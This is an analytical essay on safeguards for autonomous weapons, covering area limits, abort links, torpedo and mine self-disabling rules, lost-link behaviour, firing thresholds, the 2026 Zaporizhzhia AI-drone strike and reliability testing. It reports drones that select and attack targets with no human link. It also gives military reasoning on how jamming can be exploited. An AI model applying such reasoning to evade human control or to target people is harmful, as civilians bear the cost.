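An area limit keeps a weapon away from places where its user expects civilians or friendly troops, but the limit depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position. Suppose jamming has cut off satellite navigation, and a drone flies 5 kilometres in 250 seconds, calculating its position from its speed and heading. If its wind estimate is off by 2 metres a second, it ends up 500 metres from its calculated position. A village 300 metres outside the boundary could then be inside the area the drone searches. A commander can leave a margin around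 the village, but has to guess how large the error might be.

### The Swedish test

In a Swedish test in January 2026, a small drone chose its own target within limits that people had set. *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the drone was BAE Systems' ALMA, running software from the Swedish company Scaleout. It flew over a snow-covered range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People set the parameters and pressed the button to start, and a pilot stood by with a working link throughout but did not intervene. The drone also relied on a map that people had drawn, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026).

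A map can keep a drone out of a town, but it doesn't make the drone better at identifying targets inside the permitted area. If the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a target, it will make two such mistakes on average in an area with 200 civilian vehicles. If the commander shrinks the area until it contains 20, the average falls to 0.2, but each driver still inside runs the same 1% risk.

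Such software can even strengthen a mistake. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a winter test at Karlskoga, possibly on a different flight, since it names another drone, the Airolit S1. The software gives every detected object a weighted score, which apparently reflects its class, how often the camera has seen it and how confident the detector is. The drone pursues the object with the highest score. Some object always ranks first, so if the only vehicles in the area are a snowplough and a tractor and the detector has mislabelled both, one of them will come top. Repeated sightings may not correct the error, because whatever makes a snowplough look like a missile launcher in one frame will probably do so in the next.

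Scaleout reports that averaging many sightings brought its estimates of a target's position to within 1 to 2 metres, but averaging can't remove a bias such as a wrong label.

The label also affects the position. The drone has no device for measuring distance directly, so it calculates distance from the known size of the object:

distance = focal length × true length / length in the image.

If the software mistakes a 6-metre snowplough for a 12-metre launcher, it will estimate twice the true distance, so a snowplough 400 metres away will appear to be 800 metres away. If the permitted area begins at 600 metres, the drone will treat the snowplough as inside the area when it is outside. The error should show up as the drone approaches, because the estimated position of a stationary vehicle will keep moving. Scaleout mentions a "gating mechanism" that might reject such estimates, but does not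 explain what the mechanism rejects.

None of the three target types in Scaleout's account (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle) is an engineering vehicle. If both accounts concern the same flight, the engineering vehicle may have stood in for one of the three, as props often do in demonstrations. Such a substitution is harmless on a test range, because the organisers decide what is there. Scaleout warns that camouflage and new kinds of target will degrade the detector's performance.

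Area limits work much better when someone controls who enters. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996*, a treaty on land mines, lets armies use long-lived anti-personnel mines only inside a marked area, where a fence or other barrier and soldiers on watch keep civilians out. Few armies could enclose and guard the area a drone searches, especially behind enemy lines.

### Abort commands

An abort command lets operators act on new information, which no preset limit can do. The F-15E crew over Serbia used their link to steer a bomb away from a church, and a Patriot crew can destroy its own missile in flight. The command helps only if someone notices the error in time and the weapon has somewhere harmless to come down.

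If the same computer selects targets and processes the abort command, a crash or a software fault may disable both functions. Rockets on test ranges avoid this by carrying a separate receiver and battery for the destruct signal.

An enemy who learned the code could use the abort command to disarm every weapon that accepts it. Partly for this reason, the United States fits destruct receivers to ballistic missiles for test flights but not to the nuclear missiles it keeps ready for war. Hall warns that a cyber attack could disable an autonomous weapon or, at worst, take control of it. An abort receiver gives attackers another way to access the weapon. Encryption reduces this risk but does not prevent jamming, so designers must also decide whether a weapon that receives no signal should stop or continue.

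### Torpedoes that turn back

On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine USS *Tang* fired its last torpedo, an electric Mark 18, at a damaged Japanese ship in the Taiwan Strait. The torpedo broke the surface, turned left and circled back. The captain, Richard O'Kane, ordered full speed and tried to turn clear, but the torpedo struck the *Tang* near the stern about 20 seconds after launch. Of the 87 men aboard, 78 died. Another American submarine, USS *Tullibee*, had sunk the same way seven months earlier, leaving one survivor.

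Torpedoes of that time already had an arming delay, but it measured how far the torpedo had travelled through the water. A circling torpedo can travel the required distance and be right beside the submarine that fired it when it arms.

The remedy is a cut-out that stops the motor or disarms the warhead if the torpedo turns too far from its launch heading, which a gyroscope preserves. American submariners later found that the cut-out could also stop a torpedo that had started running inside its tube. The captain could turn the submarine around, and the torpedo would shut itself down.

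The cut-out needs a gyroscope separate from the one that steers the torpedo. In March 1942 the British cruiser HMS *Trinidad* hit itself with a torpedo in the Arctic, probably because the cold had affected the steering gyroscope, and 32 men died. A cut-out using that same gyroscope might have registered a straight course while the torpedo circled. The Mark 14 torpedo's depth recorder misled its testers in much the same way.

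Homing torpedoes are harder to make safe because they have to turn to follow a ship. A stricter cut-out prevents more of the dangerous turns but also lets more targets escape. Even a perfect cut-out protects only the submarine that fired, not a friendly ship farther along the torpedo's course.

### The Hague rules of 1907

Governments wrote safe states for weapons into law more than a century ago. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines off the coast of China, and many drifted away and kept sinking ships after the war ended. China's delegate told the 1907 Hague peace conference that the mines had killed 500 to 600 of his countrymen.

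The conference adopted a convention on naval mines and torpedoes, the eighth of that year's Hague Conventions. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they miss their target.

In an anchored mine, the pull of the mooring cable can hold a switch closed, so that the firing circuit opens if the cable snaps. This resembles the railway relay, but rust or sea growth can jam the switch closed. The rule on torpedoes does not specify how a mechanism should detect a miss, and many navies made their torpedoes sink when they ran out of power. That protects ships that pass later, but it would not have helped the *Tang*, whose torpedo was still running.

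The convention was also legally weak, because it applied only if every country in a war had joined it and it set no deadline for converting older mines. Mines still break loose and stay dangerous. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, drifting mines reached the coasts of Turkey and Romania, and in September of that year one damaged a Romanian minesweeper.

### Mines that switch themselves off

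The 1996 protocol applies to land mines and defines three ways in which a mine can end its own life.

*Self-destruction* means that an automatic mechanism destroys the munition, usually by setting it off. This is the most thorough method because it leaves little to clear, but the explosion can injure anyone nearby. It also works only if the timer and detonator still function after weeks in mud or snow.

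In *self-neutralisation*, a built-in mechanism makes the munition inoperable without destroying it, for example by moving the detonator out of line. This avoids an explosion that could hurt a passer-by, but leaves the explosive in the ground. People who clear mines usually can't tell a neutralised mine from a live one, so they have to treat every mine as live.

*Self-deactivation* means that the munition becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out for good. Of the three, this is closest to the railway signal, because it only requires a component to run out, as it would anyway. But the battery may last longer than expected, and the explosive can still go off in a fire. A separate trigger could also keep working after the battery runs out, so the protocol bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tampers with the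 mine, can still work after the mine no longer does.

Under the protocol, no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup feature that deactivates it automatically, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

These limits determine how reliable the backup must be. Let *s* be the share of mines that fail to self-destruct, and *b* the share of those in which the backup also fails. The share still working after 120 days is *sb*. If *s* is 0.1 and *sb* may not exceed 0.001, then *b* may not exceed 0.01. If 1,000 out of 10,000 mines are left after 30 days, the most allowed, the backup must disable at least 990 of them by day 120.

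A maker who tests the backup by itself and finds that it fails in 1% of all mines can conclude that the design passes only if the two devices fail independently. If they tend to fail in the same mines, *b* is much higher than 1%. In each row below, 10% of self-destruction devices and 1% of backups fail.

| How the failures are related | Mines still working after 120 days, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
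| Independent | 10 |
| Half the backup failures come from a flaw that disables both devices | about 55 |
| Every backup failure is in a mine that also failed to self-destruct | 100 |

In the middle row, a shared flaw disables both devices in 50 mines. Improving either device in the other 9,950 mines cannot bring the number in which both fail below 50, which is five times the limit, so the maker has to find the shared flaw.

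Cold weather could expose such a flaw. In the cold, a chemical timer runs slowly and an idle battery loses its charge more slowly, so a hard winter could delay both devices. But some shared failures are helpful. If one battery powers both the timer and the sensor that triggers the mine, and it dies early, the mine won't self-destruct, but it also won't go off under someone's foot.

The limits have gaps. They cover only activated mines, so a mine that landed badly and never armed does not count towards either limit. They set requirements for how makers design and build mines, but the protocol sets up no inspectors to count the mines that remain in a field. Scattered anti-vehicle mines must have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup, but only "to the extent feasible". Countries could also postpone applying the limits to existing anti-personnel mines for up to nine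 years after the protocol took effect.

A separate 1997 treaty bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it between December 2025 and February 2026, so the 1996 limits matter more. Those limits don't apply to the drone in the Swedish test, because the protocol defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground and set off by a person or vehicle. No treaty sets comparable figures for autonomous weapons, which governments discussed in Geneva in 2026 under the protocol's parent convention.

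### What stays on the ground

Field results are often much worse than design figures. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The U.S. Department of Defense put their failure rate at 1 in 10,000, which would have left about a dozen unexploded. GAO, a U.S. government auditor, reported in 2002 that a contractor had found well over 1,000 in a single sector of Kuwait. Many of them may never have activated, which would put them outside the protocol's limits, but someone still had to remove them.

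Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, called bomblets, over an area. A *dud* is a bomblet that failed to explode on landing. It is not quite as sensitive as a working mine, since a person can sometimes step over it or pick it up without setting it off. The American M26 rocket carries 644 bomblets, and according to Pentagon figures about 16% of them are duds, or roughly 100 per rocket. The protocol's limit for mines still working after 120 days would allow fewer than one in 644.

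The Israeli M85 bomblet has a self-destruction device, and tests had suggested that only 1% or 2% would remain dangerous. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation, estimated that about 10% had failed to explode. Testers often drop bomblets on hard, level ground, but in war they also land in mud, bushes and trees, where the impact may be too soft or at the wrong angle to set them off. A self-destruction device reduces the number of duds only if it still works when the bomblet has failed to explode on impact.

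The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions exempts some weapons that select their own targets. To qualify, a munition must hold fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must weigh more than 4 kilograms, be able to detect and attack a single target, and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The reasoning is that a few bomblets that search for a vehicle and switch themselves off should harm fewer civilians than hundreds that explode wherever they land. This is plausible, but it depends on both the detector and the safeguards working.

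The American CBU-105 bomb has too many submunitions to qualify, but it works on a similar principle. It releases 40 small warheads that search for vehicles with infrared and laser sensors, and those that find none should destroy themselves or go dead. Its makers and the U.S. government expected fewer than 1% to remain dangerous. In Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch found canisters from these bombs on the ground with unexploded warheads still attached, so those warheads had apparently never begun their search.

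The government that controls the territory must then clear what the devices leave behind, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). Under the protocol itself, an army that laid mines on land it no longer holds must provide technical and material assistance, but only as far as the other side permits. For other munitions, a later protocol is meant to prevent duds through "voluntary best practices", according to the preamble in the UK government's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023).

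## Whether to stop or keep attacking when contact is lost

An operator can't abort an attack if the weapon never receives the command. A link may fail because an antenna breaks, a hill blocks the signal or an enemy transmits noise on the same frequency, and the weapon often can't distinguish these causes. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what it will do after a *lost link*, the loss of communication with its operator. The design is *fail-safe* if the weapon stops attacking and *fail-deadly* if it attacks or lets an attack continue.

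### Two meanings of "fail-deadly"

Nuclear strategists call a deterrent "fail-deadly" if it ensures retaliation even when an enemy kills the people who command it. The best-known example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put on duty in 1985 because it feared an American strike could kill its leaders before they ordered a response.

According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then check whether they had lost contact with the leadership, and whether sensors had registered the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If both were true, the crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the remaining nuclear missiles. Yarynich said the designers considered a version without a crew and rejected it.

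Perimeter required signs of a nuclear explosion as well as lost contact before it could trigger retaliation. A broken cable could have cut contact with Moscow without producing the flash and radiation of an explosion. Yarynich thought that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation didn't depend on their survival could wait to see whether a doubtful warning was real. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it couldn't deter adversaries who didn't know it existed.

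A drone or gun that keeps attacking after a fault or a lost link is fail-deadly in a different sense. Perimeter was meant to strike back after its commanders were dead, whereas a drone's commanders are usually alive and may be trying to call it off. This can happen unintentionally, because a weapon will also keep attacking if its designers never gave it a way to stop.

### What a weapon can do without a link

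| Behaviour | Harm if the cause is a fault | Harm if the cause is enemy jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and wait | Real targets escape; fuel may run out over a town | The enemy protects its forces for as long as the jammer runs |
| Return to base | The mission fails; the weapon may stray into other aircraft's paths | The mission fails; the enemy may follow the weapon to its base |
| Land | It may come down on a road or a house with live explosive aboard | The enemy may capture it |
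| Destroy itself | Its owner loses a weapon; fragments may hit people below | One jammer can destroy every weapon that comes within range |
| Finish an approved attack | Nobody can call it off if a bus stops beside the target | The same, and the enemy may have swapped the target for a decoy |
| Seek new targets | Wrong attacks may continue until the ammunition runs out | The same, and the enemy can choose where this begins |

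The cause of a lost link can be hard to establish even afterwards. In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact American stealth drone, an RQ-170. Iran said it had taken control of the drone electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction.

Returning to base can fail too, because it depends on the drone's own software and navigation. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an uncrewed U.S. Navy helicopter, lost its link to its operators, and a software fault kept it from flying home as it should have. It strayed into restricted airspace near Washington before the operators regained control. If an enemy is also jamming satellite navigation, a returning drone may not find its base.

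Under the 2012 edition of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle may still attack a target that an authorised operator has already selected when communications fail, but it must not select and attack new ones. This rule could change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a new edition of the directive and requires a review every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026).

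The ordinary version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, continues an approved attack after losing contact. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator picks a target on the video and locks on to it. Software then follows the object and steers towards it, even if the link fails. But the software tracks contrast and movement without classifying what it sees, so if a bus passed in front of a moving army truck, the drone might well follow the bus. Without a link, nobody could correct it.

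Some newer Russian drones fly without a communication link. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-phone modems in the V2U drones they recovered in June and July 2025, but none in those they recovered that October and November. The V2U carries a small computer and a neural network that finds targets in the camera's picture. Because these newer drones always fly without contact, people decide before take-off whether to let them attack on their own.

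### The case for continuing

If a weapon stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop it by jamming its radio link. Jamming is also cheap, because one jammer can stop drone after drone without using up ammunition. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, says in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Russia's new Molniyas have no antennas, control channel or satellite navigation, so Ukraine's jammers have no effect on them.

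Ukraine has to shoot down Russia's AI Molniya drones because they resist jamming. They also give off no radio signals that defenders could use to find them. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports the first confirmed interception of an AI Molniya, by small interceptor drones over Zaporizhzhia in southeastern Ukraine.

The benefit of continuing an attack can be large. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) cites Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, who found that AI navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. But navigation only gets a drone to its target, and a person can still choose the target. Her figures therefore support letting a drone finish an approved attack after it loses contact, but they are much weaker evidence for letting it search for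 another target.

Some designs avoid the choice by keeping a link that an enemy can't jam. Russia is testing a Molniya drone connected to its operator by a fibre-optic cable, according to Beskrestnov. But the cable's weight reduces a drone's range and the amount of explosive it can carry.

The case for continuing to fire is strongest for a gun that protects a ship. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The frigate's Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired, and 37 sailors died. The *Stark* had not lost a link, but the attack shows what can happen when a defensive gun doesn't fire. If battle damage cuts the connection between such a gun and the ship's control room, a rule that makes the gun hold fire could let a missile sink the ship and kill the people the rule was meant to protect.

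The gun also poses less risk than a drone that searches for targets, because it stays on the ship and its crew can cut its power by hand. The 2012 directive allowed for this difference by permitting supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, though not to select people as targets.

Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that some experts would require future weapons to have AI, because an artillery shell falls without any check on what it will hit. This argument is reasonable if a drone replaces a shell, but it doesn't apply if it replaces a drone that a person was steering by video, as drones without a link often do.

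### The case against

A weapon tends to lose contact when conditions are already abnormal. It may have been hit, flown off course or entered an area full of jammers, and in each case it is more likely than usual to make a mistake.

A drone that has lost contact is more likely than average to have faulty target recognition, because damage can cause both problems. As an invented example, suppose damage spoils target recognition on 2% of flights, and half of the damaged drones also lose their link. Undamaged drones lose it on 10% of flights, mostly because of jamming. In 1,000 flights, 10 damaged drones and 98 undamaged ones lose contact. About 9% of the drones without a link therefore have faulty target recognition, compared with 2% of all drones. A rule that lets drones attack freely after losing contact gives the most freedom to a group in which this fault is more than four times as common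 as average.

Jamming can also disable several safeguards at once. If it blocks satellite navigation as well as the radio link, the drone may stray out of its permitted area when operators can't call it back or alert it to a ceasefire.

An enemy can also exploit fail-deadly behaviour. If jamming makes a drone start looking for its own targets, the enemy can switch on a jammer when the drone is above decoys or its own side. This would be risky for the enemy, whose own troops may be nearby, but it gives the enemy some control over when the weapon becomes autonomous.

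CSIS describes an incident that may show the danger of letting drones seek new targets. In May 2025, seven V2U drones left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS attributes this to the drones' software, but an operator might have redirected them, because V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems. A few weeks after the incident, Cranny-Evans (2025) wrote in *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* that it was not clear what the drones had been trained to attack.

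One compromise is to give the weapon permission to attack that expires unless the operator renews it. Each signal from the operator could allow it to attack for 60 seconds, after which it would hold fire until the next signal. Because the weapon would need repeated signals to keep attacking, most faults would stop it, but a short interruption would not. However, a weapon that attacks every ten seconds could still make six wrong attacks before its permission ran out, and an enemy with a powerful jammer could stop the weapon by blocking the signal for more than a minute.

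### How sure a weapon should be before it fires

Whether to fire without human approval depends on how likely the target is to be hostile and on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the target is hostile, *B* the harm that a right attack prevents, and *C* the harm that a wrong attack does. On average, attacking prevents *pB* of harm and causes (1 − *p*)*C*. It does more good than harm only if

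*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the weapon should attack only if

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose an unidentified aircraft is flying towards a base. Shooting it down saves 50 lives if it is an attacker and kills 200 people if it is an airliner. Firing is expected to save more lives than it takes only if the probability that the aircraft is an attacker is above 200/(50 + 200), or 0.8. On average, firing at a probability of 0.7 saves 35 lives and kills 60 people, while firing at 0.9 saves 45 and kills 20.

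The threshold is the same as for a detector that must tell tanks from tractors, where *B*/*C* is the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The threshold varies widely from place to place. On an empty sea, where the worst mistake might be to shoot down a helicopter with five people aboard, a gun that could save 50 sailors should fire if the probability that the target is an attacker is above 5/55, or about 0.09. Near an airport, the same gun would need far stronger evidence. The estimate of that probability must also account for how rare attackers are in that place.

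The formula compares only attacking now with never attacking, but a weapon that has lost its link may also be able to wait for the link to return. If *p* is 0.85 in the airliner example, attacking immediately saves 42.5 lives on average and loses 30, a net gain of 12.5. Suppose that an operator would identify the aircraft correctly, and let *q* be the chance that contact returns while there is still time to shoot. Waiting then saves 42.5*q* lives on average, which is better than attacking immediately if *q* is above about 0.29. *q* is unlikely to be that high for a ship's gun with seven seconds to stop a missile, but it often is for a drone circling a parked truck.

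The result is also reliable only if the probability is accurate. If an overconfident detector gives a score of 0.95 but is right only 70% of the time in new conditions, then with the figures above, its designers would expect each attack to save 37.5 lives on balance, but each would lose 25. Over 20 attacks, the total would be 500 lives lost instead of the 750 they expected to save.

*B* and *C* are guesses too. A correct attack may also kill bystanders, and if it killed ten on average, *B* would fall from 50 to 40 and the threshold would rise to 0.83. A wrong attack could start a war, and nobody can estimate beforehand how many people that war would kill. A commander who wants a particular answer can usually find values of *B* and *C* that produce it.

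The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that both Russia and Ukraine have joined, forbids attacks on civilians even when an attack might save more lives than it takes. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are. The treaty also protects surrendering soldiers, even though a detector might correctly label them as enemies.

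The treaty also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to cancel it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Without a link to the weapon, they can't cancel the attack even if they learn of the mistake in time. Whether a commander may lawfully release such a weapon then depends mostly on what the commander could reasonably foresee at launch.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

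On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed it to go to that station. Once close, it was to choose its exact aim point itself, most likely the propane tanks.

The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way to its target, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported two dead and nine wounded that day. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

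Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which sell for a few hundred dollars, but no antennas. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Officials said the computer's contents were not encrypted. They found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course, and code listing the kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack, including propane tanks.

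The physical evidence is good for the drones in general but weaker for the one that killed people. Officials showed reporters two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they contained its computers. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. Ukrainian officials are the only public source for what that drone contained. Russia had not publicly acknowledged the strike when Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* was published.

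The missing antennas and radio silence strongly suggest that nobody was steering the drone, but they don't show that software chose a target. A drone with no link could still fly to a fixed point that people had stored in it. Bondar called the Nvidia computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but a drone could also use that kind of computer only for navigation. The list of target types is stronger evidence that software chose a target, because a drone that only followed a route would have no use for the list.

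It is even less certain what the software was doing when the drone hit the wall. It may have already picked out a tank and turned the drone towards it, or it may still have been following the route. In the second case, a navigation error caused the deaths, and target recognition played no part. A flight log might show which happened, but the published accounts don't mention one.

Bondar also called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. CSIS, where she works, had already written that Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were all injuries, or if nobody had documented the deaths as carefully.

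### Which safeguards could have mattered

A better detector would probably not have saved the three people, because the drone crashed before it reached anything it had been trained to recognise. For the same reason, a higher firing threshold would not have helped. Even a perfect detection score would have shown only that an object was a propane tank, not that anyone had a right to attack it.

With a video link, an operator might have steered around the building. The operator would then presumably have flown into the propane tanks, as ordered, and the explosion could have killed more or fewer people than the crash into the building. Software that detected and avoided the building would have had the same result.

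The fuze offered a better chance, because the crash might not have set off the explosive if the fuze had stayed unarmed until the drone was very close to the station. However, the building stood near the station, so the drone may already have been within any arming distance a designer would have chosen. Self-destruction in the air would also have been dangerous, because it would have scattered fragments over a city. Landing might have been the least harmful response if the drone could have found empty ground, though even a landed Molniya may not be safe. Beskrestnov said the AI Molniya intercepted over Zaporizhzhia had a separate circuit to blow it up when someone opened its cover.

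None of these devices would have prevented the order to attack a petrol station. The drone hit the wrong place, so under the American definition the deaths probably resulted from an unintended engagement, but people had deliberately directed the attack at a civilian site. An army can lawfully attack a petrol station that supplies enemy forces, but the published accounts give no such reason for this attack. Kramer reports that Russia repeatedly aimed autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, as well as at military recruitment centres. V2U drones had also attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv that May, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). To protect people near those stations, the planners would have had to leave the stations off the target list.

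## How reliability is assured before deployment

When nobody can correct a weapon in flight, people have to find its faults before launch. Inspecting each unit can reveal a fault in that unit, such as a crooked sight, but testers have to vary the test conditions to find a design flaw that every copy shares.

Engineers call this work *verification and validation*. Verification checks that a system matches its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the real task. A weapon can pass one check and fail the other. The Patriot computer that classified a Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile in 2003 presumably applied its criteria as written, but the criteria were too broad for that war.

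### Inspecting units and testing designs

A factory can check the zero of every sight it makes, but testing a fuze destroys it, so an inspector can test only a sample from each batch. If 5% of a large batch are duds, the chance that a sample of *n* fuzes contains none is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 59. An inspector who fires 59 fuzes without a dud can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the batch are duds, but still doesn't know which of the remaining fuzes are duds.

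Testing more copies of a weapon doesn't expose a design flaw unless the tests include the conditions that trigger it. If a gun's software fails whenever the temperature drops below −20 Celsius, a thousand guns will all pass in a warm hall, but testing a single gun below that temperature will reveal the flaw.

Testing is difficult because there are so many combinations of conditions. If testers consider six conditions, such as temperature, light, terrain, range, target speed and jamming, and allow five settings for each, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. A set of 25 tests can cover every pair of settings, so it will reveal a flaw that appears whenever the weapon operates in the dark on snowy terrain. But if the flaw also requires jamming, the tests have only a one-in-five chance of including the right combination, because they cover 25 of the 125 possible combinations of settings for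 any three conditions.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Since testers can't try everything, they need a way to decide what to try first. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail. For each failure, they write down the cause, the effect and how someone could detect it. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to rank the failures. The scores below are invented.

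| Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun sight is off by 1 milliradian | Knock during transport | Shots land 0.8 metres to one side at 800 metres | 8 | 5 | 3 | 120 |
| Gun sight goes blank | Broken cable | Gun can't aim | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Classifier labels an ambulance as an army truck | Too few ambulances in the training images | Every copy may attack ambulances | 10 | 3 | 9 | 270 |
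| Classifier misses an army truck at dusk | No dusk images in training | Target escapes | 3 | 6 | 6 | 108 |

Mislabelling an ambulance is the rarest failure, but it ranks highest because it does the most harm and is the hardest to notice. Engineers might add ambulances to the training images, then test the classifier on different ambulances. Firing a few calibration rounds after every move is a simpler remedy for the crooked sight.

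Multiplying the scores can hide how severe a failure is. The crooked sight and the missed truck get almost the same product, although a crooked sight can kill a bystander and a missed truck usually means only a missed target. A sensible team looks at the most severe failures first, whatever their product. The scores also depend on the engineers' beliefs. The staff who tested the Mark 14 torpedo would have called a depth error easy to detect, because they trusted their depth recorder.

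Failure frequency is an especially doubtful measure for software. The Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, warns that the probability of a software failure is hard to determine. The standard instead grades software by how much control the software has, and calls for the most thorough analysis and testing where the software could cause a catastrophe and nobody could intervene.

Analyzing a system part by part can also miss failures that arise between parts. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, although no single part has failed. They therefore extend the analysis beyond components to the loop in which a system senses and acts, to whether it stays within its authority, and to the network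 of people and machines around it. This broader analysis might have helped prevent a Patriot from shooting down an F/A-18 in 2003, but only if someone had thought to ask what would happen when an officer readied a launcher during a false alarm.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong object with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below *p* need enough trials that a weapon with a rate of exactly *p* would get through them only 5% of the time:

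(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For small *p*, this is close to 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 410 years |

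These figures are for tests that permit no failures. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a test that permits one failure needs about 4,740 trials, and a test that permits two needs about 6,290. Testers have to set the number of permitted failures beforehand, because extending the test each time the weapon fails gives an unreliable weapon extra chances to pass.

A weapon that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A maker who wants to be reasonably sure of passing has to build a weapon far more reliable than required.

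An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. If the Patriot batteries of 2003 had judged one friendly aircraft on each of the coalition's 41,000 sorties and misjudged 1 in 1,000, they would have attacked about 41 friendly aircraft instead of two.

Engineers can sometimes avoid a very large number of trials by testing parts separately. For a fuze with two locks, 2,995 simulated accidents per lock, or about 6,000 in all, could support a claim that both locks would fail in no more than one accident in a million. That claim holds only if the locks fail independently, which the separate tests can't establish.

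### Butler and Finelli on very low failure rates

In their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined this problem for software on which lives depend. They considered failure rates as low as one in a billion hours, a common target for airliner controls. By the formula above, testers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate that rate, which would take some 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers running at once.

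As programmers fix bugs, software fails less often, and testers can fit a curve to the failure record to predict how rare failures will become. Butler and Finelli found that these *reliability growth* models still needed impractical amounts of testing to support a claim of very low failure rates.

Another approach is redundancy, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each answer. If the versions failed independently, they would almost never fail together. But experiments found that separately written versions often failed on the same inputs, perhaps because the teams found the same parts of the problem hard. It is also hard to test whether failures are independent at such low rates, because joint failures, too, would be so rare that nobody has time to observe them.

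Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing can't establish software failure rates as low as one per billion hours, with or without redundancy. A program may be that reliable, but nobody can show it by running the program.

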